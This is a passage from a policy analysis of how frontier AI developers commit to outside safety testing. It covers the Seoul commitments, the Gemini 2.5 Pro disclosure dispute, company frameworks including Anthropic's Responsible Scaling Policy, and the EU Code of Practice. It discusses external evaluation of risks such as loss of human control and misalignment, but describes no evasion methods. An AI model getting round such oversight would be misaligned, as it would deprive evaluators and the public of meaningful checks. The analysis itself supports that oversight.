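The commitments had their most public test in 2025, over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the dates below come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and from Harry Booth's August 2025 article in TIME. A model card is the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model.

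| Date in 2025 | What Google did or disclosed |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, with no safety report |
| 3 April | Explained that it had run safety tests but had no model card because the release was experimental |
| By 9 April | Had not answered journalists who asked whether the UK or US government institutes had tested the model |
| 16 April | Published a short model card that did not mention outside testing |
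| 28 April | Added 17 pages on specific evaluations and mentioned "third-party external testers", unnamed |
| June | Published a technical report that described the outside testing but named no testers |
| 29 August | Named three outside testers, and confirmed that the UK institute had received the model only after 25 March |

The June report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the testing in some detail. Google paid outside groups, which it chose for their expertise in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The groups had "black-box" access for a number of weeks, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers but not look inside the model. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports. Google's experts then reviewed the data and decided how severe each finding was.

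According to the report, the groups worked mainly on a preview labelled 05-06 and "did not test the final model candidate". If the label is a date, Google gave them that preview about six weeks after it released the model to the public. Some outside testing presumably began earlier, since the model card mentioned it on 28 April. Google did no outside testing of its smaller Flash models, because the programme concentrates on the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability.

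On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. News reports that day counted 60 UK parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the devolved legislatures. The signatories accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". They complained that Google had released the model without a safety report, that the model card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether bodies such as the UK institute took part. They also rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it.

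In April, Google called suggestions that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", Kahn and Nolan reported. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's later reply to the letter, in which the company said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. Google added that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI [the UK institute] and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google told TIME that the outside testers were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

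### Could the text show either side wrong?

Google's firmest duty was to assess the model's risks before deploying it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, argued that the thin model card suggested Google had released the model before completing its safety tests, Kahn and Nolan reported. Google would be in breach if someone could prove that it made no assessment before deployment. It might not be in breach if it assessed some risks first and the rest later, since the text sets no standard for a complete assessment. Google said it had carried out internal evaluations before release (Nolan and Kahn 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The June report attributes some internal tests to a version labelled 03-25, the day of the release, but doesn't date the tests, so it doesn't show whether they were done before release.

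The UK institute's late access does very little to show that Google broke the commitment as written, although it looks like the most damaging fact because such an institute exists largely to test models before release. Commitment I doesn't require any outside evaluation, and on a plain reading of the footnote, the institute doesn't belong to Google's home government. Even if it did, "such as" would make it only one of many possible evaluators. The letter's summary of the commitment is stronger than the original. It says Google promised safety tests "before deploying" with input from "independent third-party evaluators" as appropriate, but this joins phrases from two sentences, only one of which uses the firm "will". PauseAI is more careful in its background paper, where it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of commitment I.

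The argument over the word "experimental" matters less than both sides seemed to think. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing safety information, for deployed models or any others, so Google didn't need the label to excuse a late model card. The label does affect how one describes the outside testing. The testers working on the May preview came after deployment if it happened on 25 March, but before it if deployment meant the final version in June. The text doesn't define deployment, but the signatories' definition is surely closer to what most people mean by the word, since Google had offered the model to all of its free users by June.

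The critics' strongest case concerns Commitment VIII. PauseAI's background paper accuses Google of having "explicitly violated" it by not disclosing whether governments took part in testing, even when reporters asked. A phrase like "third-party external testers" doesn't tell a reader whether a government was among them, and it is hard to see how a company can explain governments' involvement without disclosing whether there was any. But nothing in VIII obliges a company to answer reporters, name its testers or give its explanation by a set date. Google could also point to the general descriptions of outside testing in its earlier technical reports. By the end of August, it had told a magazine whether governments were involved.

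The text therefore can't settle whether Google or its critics are right. The critics can still maintain that an explanation five months late, and only after a public letter, wasn't what anyone meant by transparency. The letter's signatories asked Google for three things the text lacks: a definition of deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, a published timeline for safety reports on all future models, and disclosure for each release of which agencies and third parties test it and exactly when. If the Seoul commitments had included these, anyone could have resolved most of the dispute from the dates in the table.

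Nobody was responsible for ruling on compliance. In July a member of parliament asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its institute was in discussions with the major developers. She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether Google had complied.

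OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Google's first model card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. PauseAI's UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. He wanted "real regulation" instead of pledges.

### An attempt to fill in "before and during training"

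Commitment I contains another "as appropriate", which has drawn less attention. Companies will assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Two months before the Gemini release, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge tried to make that phrase more specific in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025). Belfield read it together with the transparency promise in commitment VII and asked what a company could disclose before a large training run begins, and to whom.

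His list has eight items:

- when training should start and end
- how much computing power it will use
- what the training data include, for example biological sequences
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor the model during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and what powers it
- what security measures protect it
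- which internal teams and outside bodies will evaluate and red-team the model, with what resources, and for how many weeks or months

Some of these items can be used to check others. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and its computing power and data, imply roughly how capable a model of a given size should be. If a company announced a huge training run but predicted only a modestly capable model, governments would have reason to ask questions.

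The last item bears directly on outside testing. A company that names its testers and their time in advance makes a prediction that others can check after training and again at release. Knowing when a model will be ready also lets a testing institute keep staff free. A company that announced no outside testers, as "if at all" permits, or gave them too little time would face what Belfield calls "reasonable questions" about its rigour. Those questions would come before release, while the company could still change its plan.

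He expected few objections to this item. The information would be easy to share because companies already have it, and he thought they were unlikely to consider it commercially sensitive because they publish it after training anyway. The Gemini case is evidence against him on that point. Google published its testers' working conditions but left their names out of its June report and did not name any until August.

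For more sensitive items, Belfield suggests two levels of disclosure. A company could state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. For training dates, computing power and data, he sets out the commercial cost and the public benefit and concludes that someone must weigh them, but doesn't specify who. Under the Seoul text that would be the company, so his list makes the disclosures much more precise but still lets the company decide whether to make them. He wrote the paper to start a discussion, and throughout it he describes what companies "could" share.

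If Google had followed the last item, it would have announced before training whether the UK institute would test Gemini 2.5 Pro and for how long. The letter's signatories could then have compared a specific promise with what happened.

### What has become of the commitments

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the commitments in February 2025, just before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the text, lists that addition as its last update.

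The Paris summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks, and many companies missed it or published something incomplete. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper from November 2025, found that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework, including all three of the Chinese signatories it counted. METR's December 2025 list of the twelve companies with published frameworks also leaves out eight signatories, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral AI.

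Outsiders could name these companies because the promise to publish a framework came with a deadline, and anyone can check whether a framework was published. Nobody could make a similar list of companies that failed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, observed that speakers in Paris emphasised AI's benefits over its risks. He called the future of such standards an open question, though he also saw the Seoul commitments reflected in a set of Chinese commitments. The frameworks have lasted better than the summit process that called for them, and new laws increasingly build on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many of their commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

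## Company safety frameworks: outside testing under conditions the company judges

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments wrote their own safety frameworks, so any of them could have replaced "as appropriate" with a definite promise of outside testing. Most kept a condition and left it to themselves to decide whether it was met.

The table below compares five frameworks' wording on outsiders. The Anthropic rows come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, and the OpenAI row from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In a separate May 2026 document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The Google DeepMind and Meta wording comes from METR's December 2025 comparison, and the xAI row reflects Stelling and colleagues' reading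 of xAI's 2025 framework.

| Framework | Operative words | Trigger | Who judges the trigger | Timing and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on evaluations | "by external parties as appropriate" | Appropriateness | Nobody named, so in practice Anthropic | Nothing |
| Anthropic, on review of its Risk Reports | "will complete a full external review process" | A report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions | Anthropic for capability; its executives, board or trust for redactions | Reviewers get the report within a week of the board, and 30 days to comment; no promise of access to a model |
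| OpenAI | "will work with third-parties" | A deployment "warrants deeper testing", and testing is "available and feasible" | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" | A model has a dangerous capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk | Nobody named, so in practice Google | Information only |
| Meta | "internal and, where appropriate, external experts" | Appropriateness | Nobody named, so in practice Meta | Nothing |
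| xAI | No process for outsiders to verify safeguards or security | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The Google DeepMind wording is about telling a government what the company already knows, so Google could honour it in full without allowing any outside testing.

None of these clauses specifies how many days a tester will have with a model, which version the tester will receive, or whether that version will still refuse harmful requests. The only numbers are in Anthropic's clause on outside review, under which reviewers read a document rather than test a model.

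### Anthropic's reviewers get a report, not a model

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and some it uses only internally. The report must document evaluations of each model "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". As in the Seoul text, "as appropriate" means that a report listing no outside evaluations still complies. While drafting a report, Anthropic "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties". "Usually" allows exceptions, and "trusted" presumably means trusted by Anthropic.

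Anthropic is much more definite about outside review. Its promise to "work toward" a regular practice of public review is one it could keep for years without establishing the practice, but at a minimum it will complete a full review with at least one outside reviewer whenever a Risk Report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and its redactions must be so significant that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

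The condition about redactions is reasonable, because outsiders can check a nearly complete report themselves and need a reviewer mainly when the company has withheld a lot. Redactions count as significant if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body in Anthropic's governance) thinks so. The trust can also request a review when neither condition holds, although Anthropic may keep that review private. Under OpenAI's clause, only OpenAI has a say.

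Anthropic alone judges whether a model meets the capability condition, which creates the same circularity as the G7's "commensurate". If the company concludes that a model is below the threshold, it can publish a heavily redacted report on that model without outside review. Readers of that report can't check whether the model really is below the threshold.

Unlike the White House and Seoul texts, Anthropic's framework spells out what independence means for compulsory reviews. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, which would exclude a former employee who still held shares. None of these people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. Reviewers also need significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

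The wording on income is looser. The policy excludes teams that "depend entirely" on Anthropic and its peers for their income, standing and success, so a group that earned 90% of its money from AI companies would arguably qualify. The policy also leaves unclear whether a fee from Anthropic counts as a financial interest.

Anthropic can withhold parts of the report from reviewers only when it must do so to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers assess the report's reasoning, list their disagreements and judge whether the public redactions were justified. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But they have no right under the policy to run a better test if they suspect that Anthropic's staff underestimated a model.

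Anthropic's timetable allows long delays in outside review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust, and outside reviewers may not get it until a week after that. The company will "try to work toward" having the outside review finished before the board looks at the report.

Risk Reports also aren't tied to model releases, so a new model can be out for about seven months before one has to cover it. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If that date is 1 January and Anthropic launches a model on 2 January, the report published on 31 January can leave the model out, and the next report isn't due until the end of July. Anthropic would have to publish a separate analysis sooner if the model were significantly more capable than those it had already analysed, but the minimum requirement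 for outside review applies only to Risk Reports.

Anthropic also promises that roughly once a year it "will commission a third-party review" of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The wording is firm, and the audit doesn't depend on a condition that the company judges. But it covers procedures, not outcomes. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic published every Risk Report on time without assessing whether the reports were right.

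### The threshold dispute of November 2026

Whether the capability condition had been met became a practical question in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

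Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In the policy's example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Because yearly gains multiply, a year at double the pace brings $9^2$, an 81-fold gain. A year at $r$ times the ordinary pace brings a gain of $9^r$.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article that compared the company's documents. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to the private version and other internal data, and calculated that the private version's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Both statements are accurate,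 but somebody who read only the public version couldn't have known how close the figure was to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't, Zinner reports. Anthropic's conclusion may therefore well have been right. Still, the case shows how much an outside reader of the full evidence can add on the question that determines whether Anthropic must have such a reader.

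Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

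The effect of this on the duty of outside review is less clear. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold". If Anthropic has met the threshold through a forecast, and no existing model has crossed it, then read literally, the policy requires no review because Anthropic still has no highly capable model. But the policy also describes the threshold as "intended to reflect our definition of *highly capable* models", which suggests that Anthropic expected meeting the threshold and having a highly capable model to coincide.

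Requiring a review would better fit the clause's purpose, but its literal wording favours the reading that doesn't require one. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and so decides which reading applies, though the trust could make that decision unnecessary by requesting a review itself. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

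The policy also has a table of what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold. It lists Risk Reports "subject to external review by at least one" party that is expert, credible, candid and disinterested, with no condition about redactions. This entry adds no duty, because a footnote describes that column as an overview that doesn't indicate "any separate or additional plans".

### Two revisions: firmer about reviews, looser about testing

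Anthropic's review clause dates from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. The rewrite also dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. It now divides its promises into plans it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

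Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused while developers with weaker safeguards went ahead, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic said the revision kept what had worked while making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

The change affects what happens after a bad result from outside testing. Suppose outside testers convince Anthropic before launch that a model could help cause a catastrophe and that its safeguards don't work. Under version 2.2, the company would have had to hold the model back or break its central promise. Under version 3.4, it still promises to maintain certain safeguards, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide about deployment and then explain why the benefits justify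 the risks.

Anthropic still has a firm duty to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The company notes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies. It clarified in version 3.1 that it can pause whenever it wants. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, though that wording doesn't require it to pause.

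*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That is a fair defence of dropping the pledge to pause, but it doesn't explain why the company can't promise testers any time with a model when it can promise reviewers 30 days with a document.

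The wording on outside input has also loosened, from "will solicit input" in version 2.2 to "will usually also seek feedback" in version 3.4. An assessment that involved no outsiders could now be one of the exceptions that "usually" allows.

The review clause, by contrast, has become firmer. Version 2.2's strongest wording on final decisions was "may also solicit". The current version requires review and sets a standard of independence and a timetable. Anthropic has also tightened the clause since February. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of revisions (2026). In July, version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it redacts something from a public Risk Report, although Anthropic wrote that its previous report already did this.

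OpenAI's revision is simpler to judge. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave its Preparedness team a list of standing tasks, one of which was to "coordinate with the Trustworthy AI team for third-party auditing". That sentence left out who the auditors would be and what they would examine. But it took for granted that auditing would happen, and a team that had never arranged any would have struggled to say it was doing the job. Under version 2, third-party evaluation depends on whether OpenAI deems a deployment to warrant it. The new clause is clearer about what outsiders would do and looser about whether they will do it at all. (Version 2 does call for independent security audits for models that reach its "High" capability level.)

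### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, of the risk management group SaferAI, made the most detailed attempt to measure this looseness in a study of twelve frameworks. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas covering how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the whole process. They gave each framework one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). They weighted the criteria by importance and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

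Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it doesn't reflect the 2026 changes.

The researchers lowered a company's score on each criterion affected by discretionary wording, rather than scoring vagueness separately. A company that "may consider" a practice therefore got less credit than one that "will" do it. They reasoned that a framework is supposed to set a company's practices before a risk appears, so that others can examine them, and that discretionary wording weakens that function. This helps explain why Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, whose framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a different scorecard that also counts what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind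 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's place in the study therefore reflects what it has written down and isn't evidence that it behaves more safely.

Two criteria asked whether a framework provides for outsiders to verify that protections are good enough.

| Criterion | Highest score | Frameworks that describe a process |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verification of security against theft of the model | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
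| Outside verification of safeguards against misuse | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |

OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, made verification of their safeguards discretionary. Anthropic scored 10% on the criterion for safeguard verification for its promise to "solicit input".

All twelve companies scored zero on a further criterion because none had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. An evaluator could have excellent access to a model and still need the company's permission to publish. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy partly fills this gap by restricting compulsory reviewers only on confidential matters, but it contains no similar promise to model testers.

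Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their criteria are aspirational and come from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, and discretion may be a pragmatic response to technical uncertainty. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51% overall, with 28% for risk analysis and 75% for governance. The field's youth is therefore a better excuse for weak methods of measuring risk than for weak oversight, because good oversight provisions already exist and most companies haven't adopted them.

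Outside verification only partly fits that contrast. The highest score any company received on either criterion in the table was 25%, so in 2025 no company had a good clause for others to copy. But, as with the White House commitments, companies could have drafted one without waiting for better science.

The scores reflect what the frameworks contain, but a company can do far more than it promises, or less. Choosing between a score of 25% and 50%, for example, is partly a matter of judgement, although four researchers were involved in scoring and reviewing. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers acknowledge that auditing could make up for vague wording, because an auditor can check what a company does, but this works only if the company can't treat the audit as optional.

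### What silence on days and access permits

A developer whose framework doesn't mention time or access can offer very different arrangements under the same words. One example is OpenAI's 2025 release of its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and train further. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make them, OpenAI's staff trained the models to be as harmful as possible in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and measured the result. OpenAI then asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because the training took so many resources. Over several weeks, the outsiders received records of the evaluations and recommended improvements.

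This was a serious exercise, and a second team repeating the same expensive training might have learned little. But it was closer to an audit than to an independent evaluation, because the outsiders judged results that OpenAI had produced. The framework allows either, and if a critic insisted on a fresh test, OpenAI could answer that one wasn't "feasible".

In 2026, METR worked with Anthropic under three sets of terms within about ten weeks. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days through an API that also showed the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about capabilities and controls, and an interview with one staff member. METR called its assessment preliminary. It was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and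 edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Visible reasoning helps a tester see how a model reached an answer, but Anthropic's policy requires neither that access nor the ten days. Anthropic would also have complied with two days and no visible reasoning, or with no outside test at all if it judged that none was appropriate.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a lighter arrangement. The reviewers, who are METR researchers, relied solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. Version 3.4 promises to restrict compulsory reviews only on confidential matters, and a veto would have been hard to reconcile with that promise.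 The promise didn't apply here because Anthropic hadn't concluded that any model was highly capable. The researchers expected different terms in future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as an employee.

METR had much deeper access for its November work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but this time there were limits on what it could publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the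 right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Zinner, the evidence it couldn't discuss included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic relied on five days later when it declared that it had met its threshold.

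## The EU code of practice: outside evaluation by default, with written exceptions

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (published 10 July 2025), which is much firmer about outside evaluation than their own frameworks. A signatory must bring in outside evaluators before it releases one of its most advanced models, unless it can justify one of two exceptions in writing.

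The code accompanies the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Developers must evaluate such models and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but the Act gives little detail on how. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code over about nine months to supply that detail. Its chapter on safety and security deals with outside evaluation, and the other two cover transparency and copyright.

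Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. A signatory can point to the code, but the code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that Meta had declined to sign.

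The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the smaller ones may not have signed the safety chapter, which is optional for companies with no systemic-risk models. xAI signed only that chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would.

### What the default requires

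The main duty, set out in an appendix, requires signatories to evaluate a model themselves and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" do so. A developer therefore can't substitute its own staff's tests for outside evaluation. It must also make sure the outside evaluation happens, whereas under the Seoul commitments companies need only consider any outside results that exist.

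The duty applies separately to each systemic risk, so a developer can't count an outside test of a model's hacking skills as an outside test of its knowledge of pathogens. Every signatory has to assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

These evaluations are part of a full risk assessment that the developer must complete before it places the model on the EU market. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, even for free. If the code had applied in March 2025, calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" would not have exempted Google from this deadline. The deadline does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

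The code's glossary defines independence. An evaluator can have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates, and must be free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. This excludes a consultancy that lives off one developer's fees. It is less clear about an evaluator that gets a tenth of its income from the developer, because "no dependence" sounds absolute but dependence is a matter of degree. The definition also looks at only one developer at a time. An evaluator that earned a quarter of its income from each of four developers might not depend on any one of them, yet it would depend entirely on the industry. (Anthropic's policy, although looser about income in other ways, does count its peers.)

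Evaluators must also know the risk well, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

In return, they must get "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. Access includes, "as appropriate", the model's written reasoning and technical data such as activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. It also includes the version with the fewest safety measures, such as one trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse. The grammar leaves unclear whether "as appropriate" applies to that version too. If it doesn't, the developer must supply that version every time, because under the glossary "including" introduces a required minimum.

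The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Because this is an example and not a binding minimum, a developer that allowed 15 days wouldn't automatically be in breach, but it would need a reason for treating its case as unusual. The company frameworks don't specify how many days testers get.

The developer reports the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The developer has to include any available reports from the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, describe the access and resources they had, and explain whether and how they influenced the decision to release. A bad finding doesn't block a release by itself, but a signatory may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It has to justify that judgement to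 the AI Office, which may have the evaluators' report.

After release, a separate measure requires the developer to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to that version's least restricted counterpart. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. None of the twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had a promise like this. The code sets no such time limit for evaluators who work before release. It provides only that they should keep control over publishing their findings when the developer includes their report.

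### The two exceptions

A developer can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of company practices by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises this as a model "already proven comparably safe". That overstates the test, because the code says a model "may be considered" similarly safe, and the developer does the considering. Still, three conditions must all hold:

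- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the two models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

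The reference model must also meet three conditions. First, either it was on the market before the code was published, or it went through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. Second, the developer must know the model's inner workings, so it will usually be one of the developer's own. Third, the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

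A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference even if no outsider evaluated it. That weakness matters less as models improve, since a new frontier model will rarely score as low as one from mid-2025.

A series of small gains could be a more lasting problem. Suppose each new version scores 2% higher than the last, and the developer calls each gain minor. After ten versions the score has risen by 22%, since $1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$, but no step required outside evaluators. The code may allow this, because it doesn't specify whether a model that was exempt from outside evaluation has still "completed the full" risk assessment and can therefore be the reference for the next one.

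The other exception applies to developers that "fail to appoint" a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying any evaluators they identify. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. This period is separate from the 20 days for testing, so a developer that follows both examples needs at least eight weeks. But the code introduces the public call with "such as", so a developer could instead write directly to a dozen evaluators.

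The word "early" probably constrains developers more than the number of days does, because a developer can't start looking a week before launch and then report that no evaluator was available. It might still offer a fee so low that nobody accepts, although the AI Office could refuse to count that as a search. A developer that uses this exception has to consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to postpone the release.

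### How the clause changed between drafts

The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, was closer to the Seoul wording. Signatories would "enable meaningful independent expert" assessment of their models "as appropriate". In a more detailed clause, they would commit to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" without that qualifier. The drafters asked readers who should count as an appropriate evaluator and when outside assessment would be unnecessary.

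The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, limited the duty of outside assessment to risks where the developer couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The drafters explained that some respondents had wanted stricter requirements and others a fully voluntary commitment. Developers had objected that there were too few established evaluators, and feared outside assessment would become a system of official approval before release.

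In their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of developers wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only when both of the draft's conditions held, rather than either one. The draft would have required outside assessment for a company with a strong biology team whose model had new biological abilities, but the developers' version would not even have encouraged it, because the company had the expertise. The developers also called access beyond the ordinary programming interface a "red line", citing security and intellectual property, and opposed letting assessors publish their results.

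Civil society groups disagreed about the third draft, published in March 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment, though it thought the safeguards overall were much weaker than in the first draft. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, objected that companies could still claim exemptions based on their internal expertise or on "similarly safe" models. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They compared companies that rely on internal tests to students who write and grade their own exams, and asked why AI models should be exempt from third-party checks that the EU requires for syringes and boilers.

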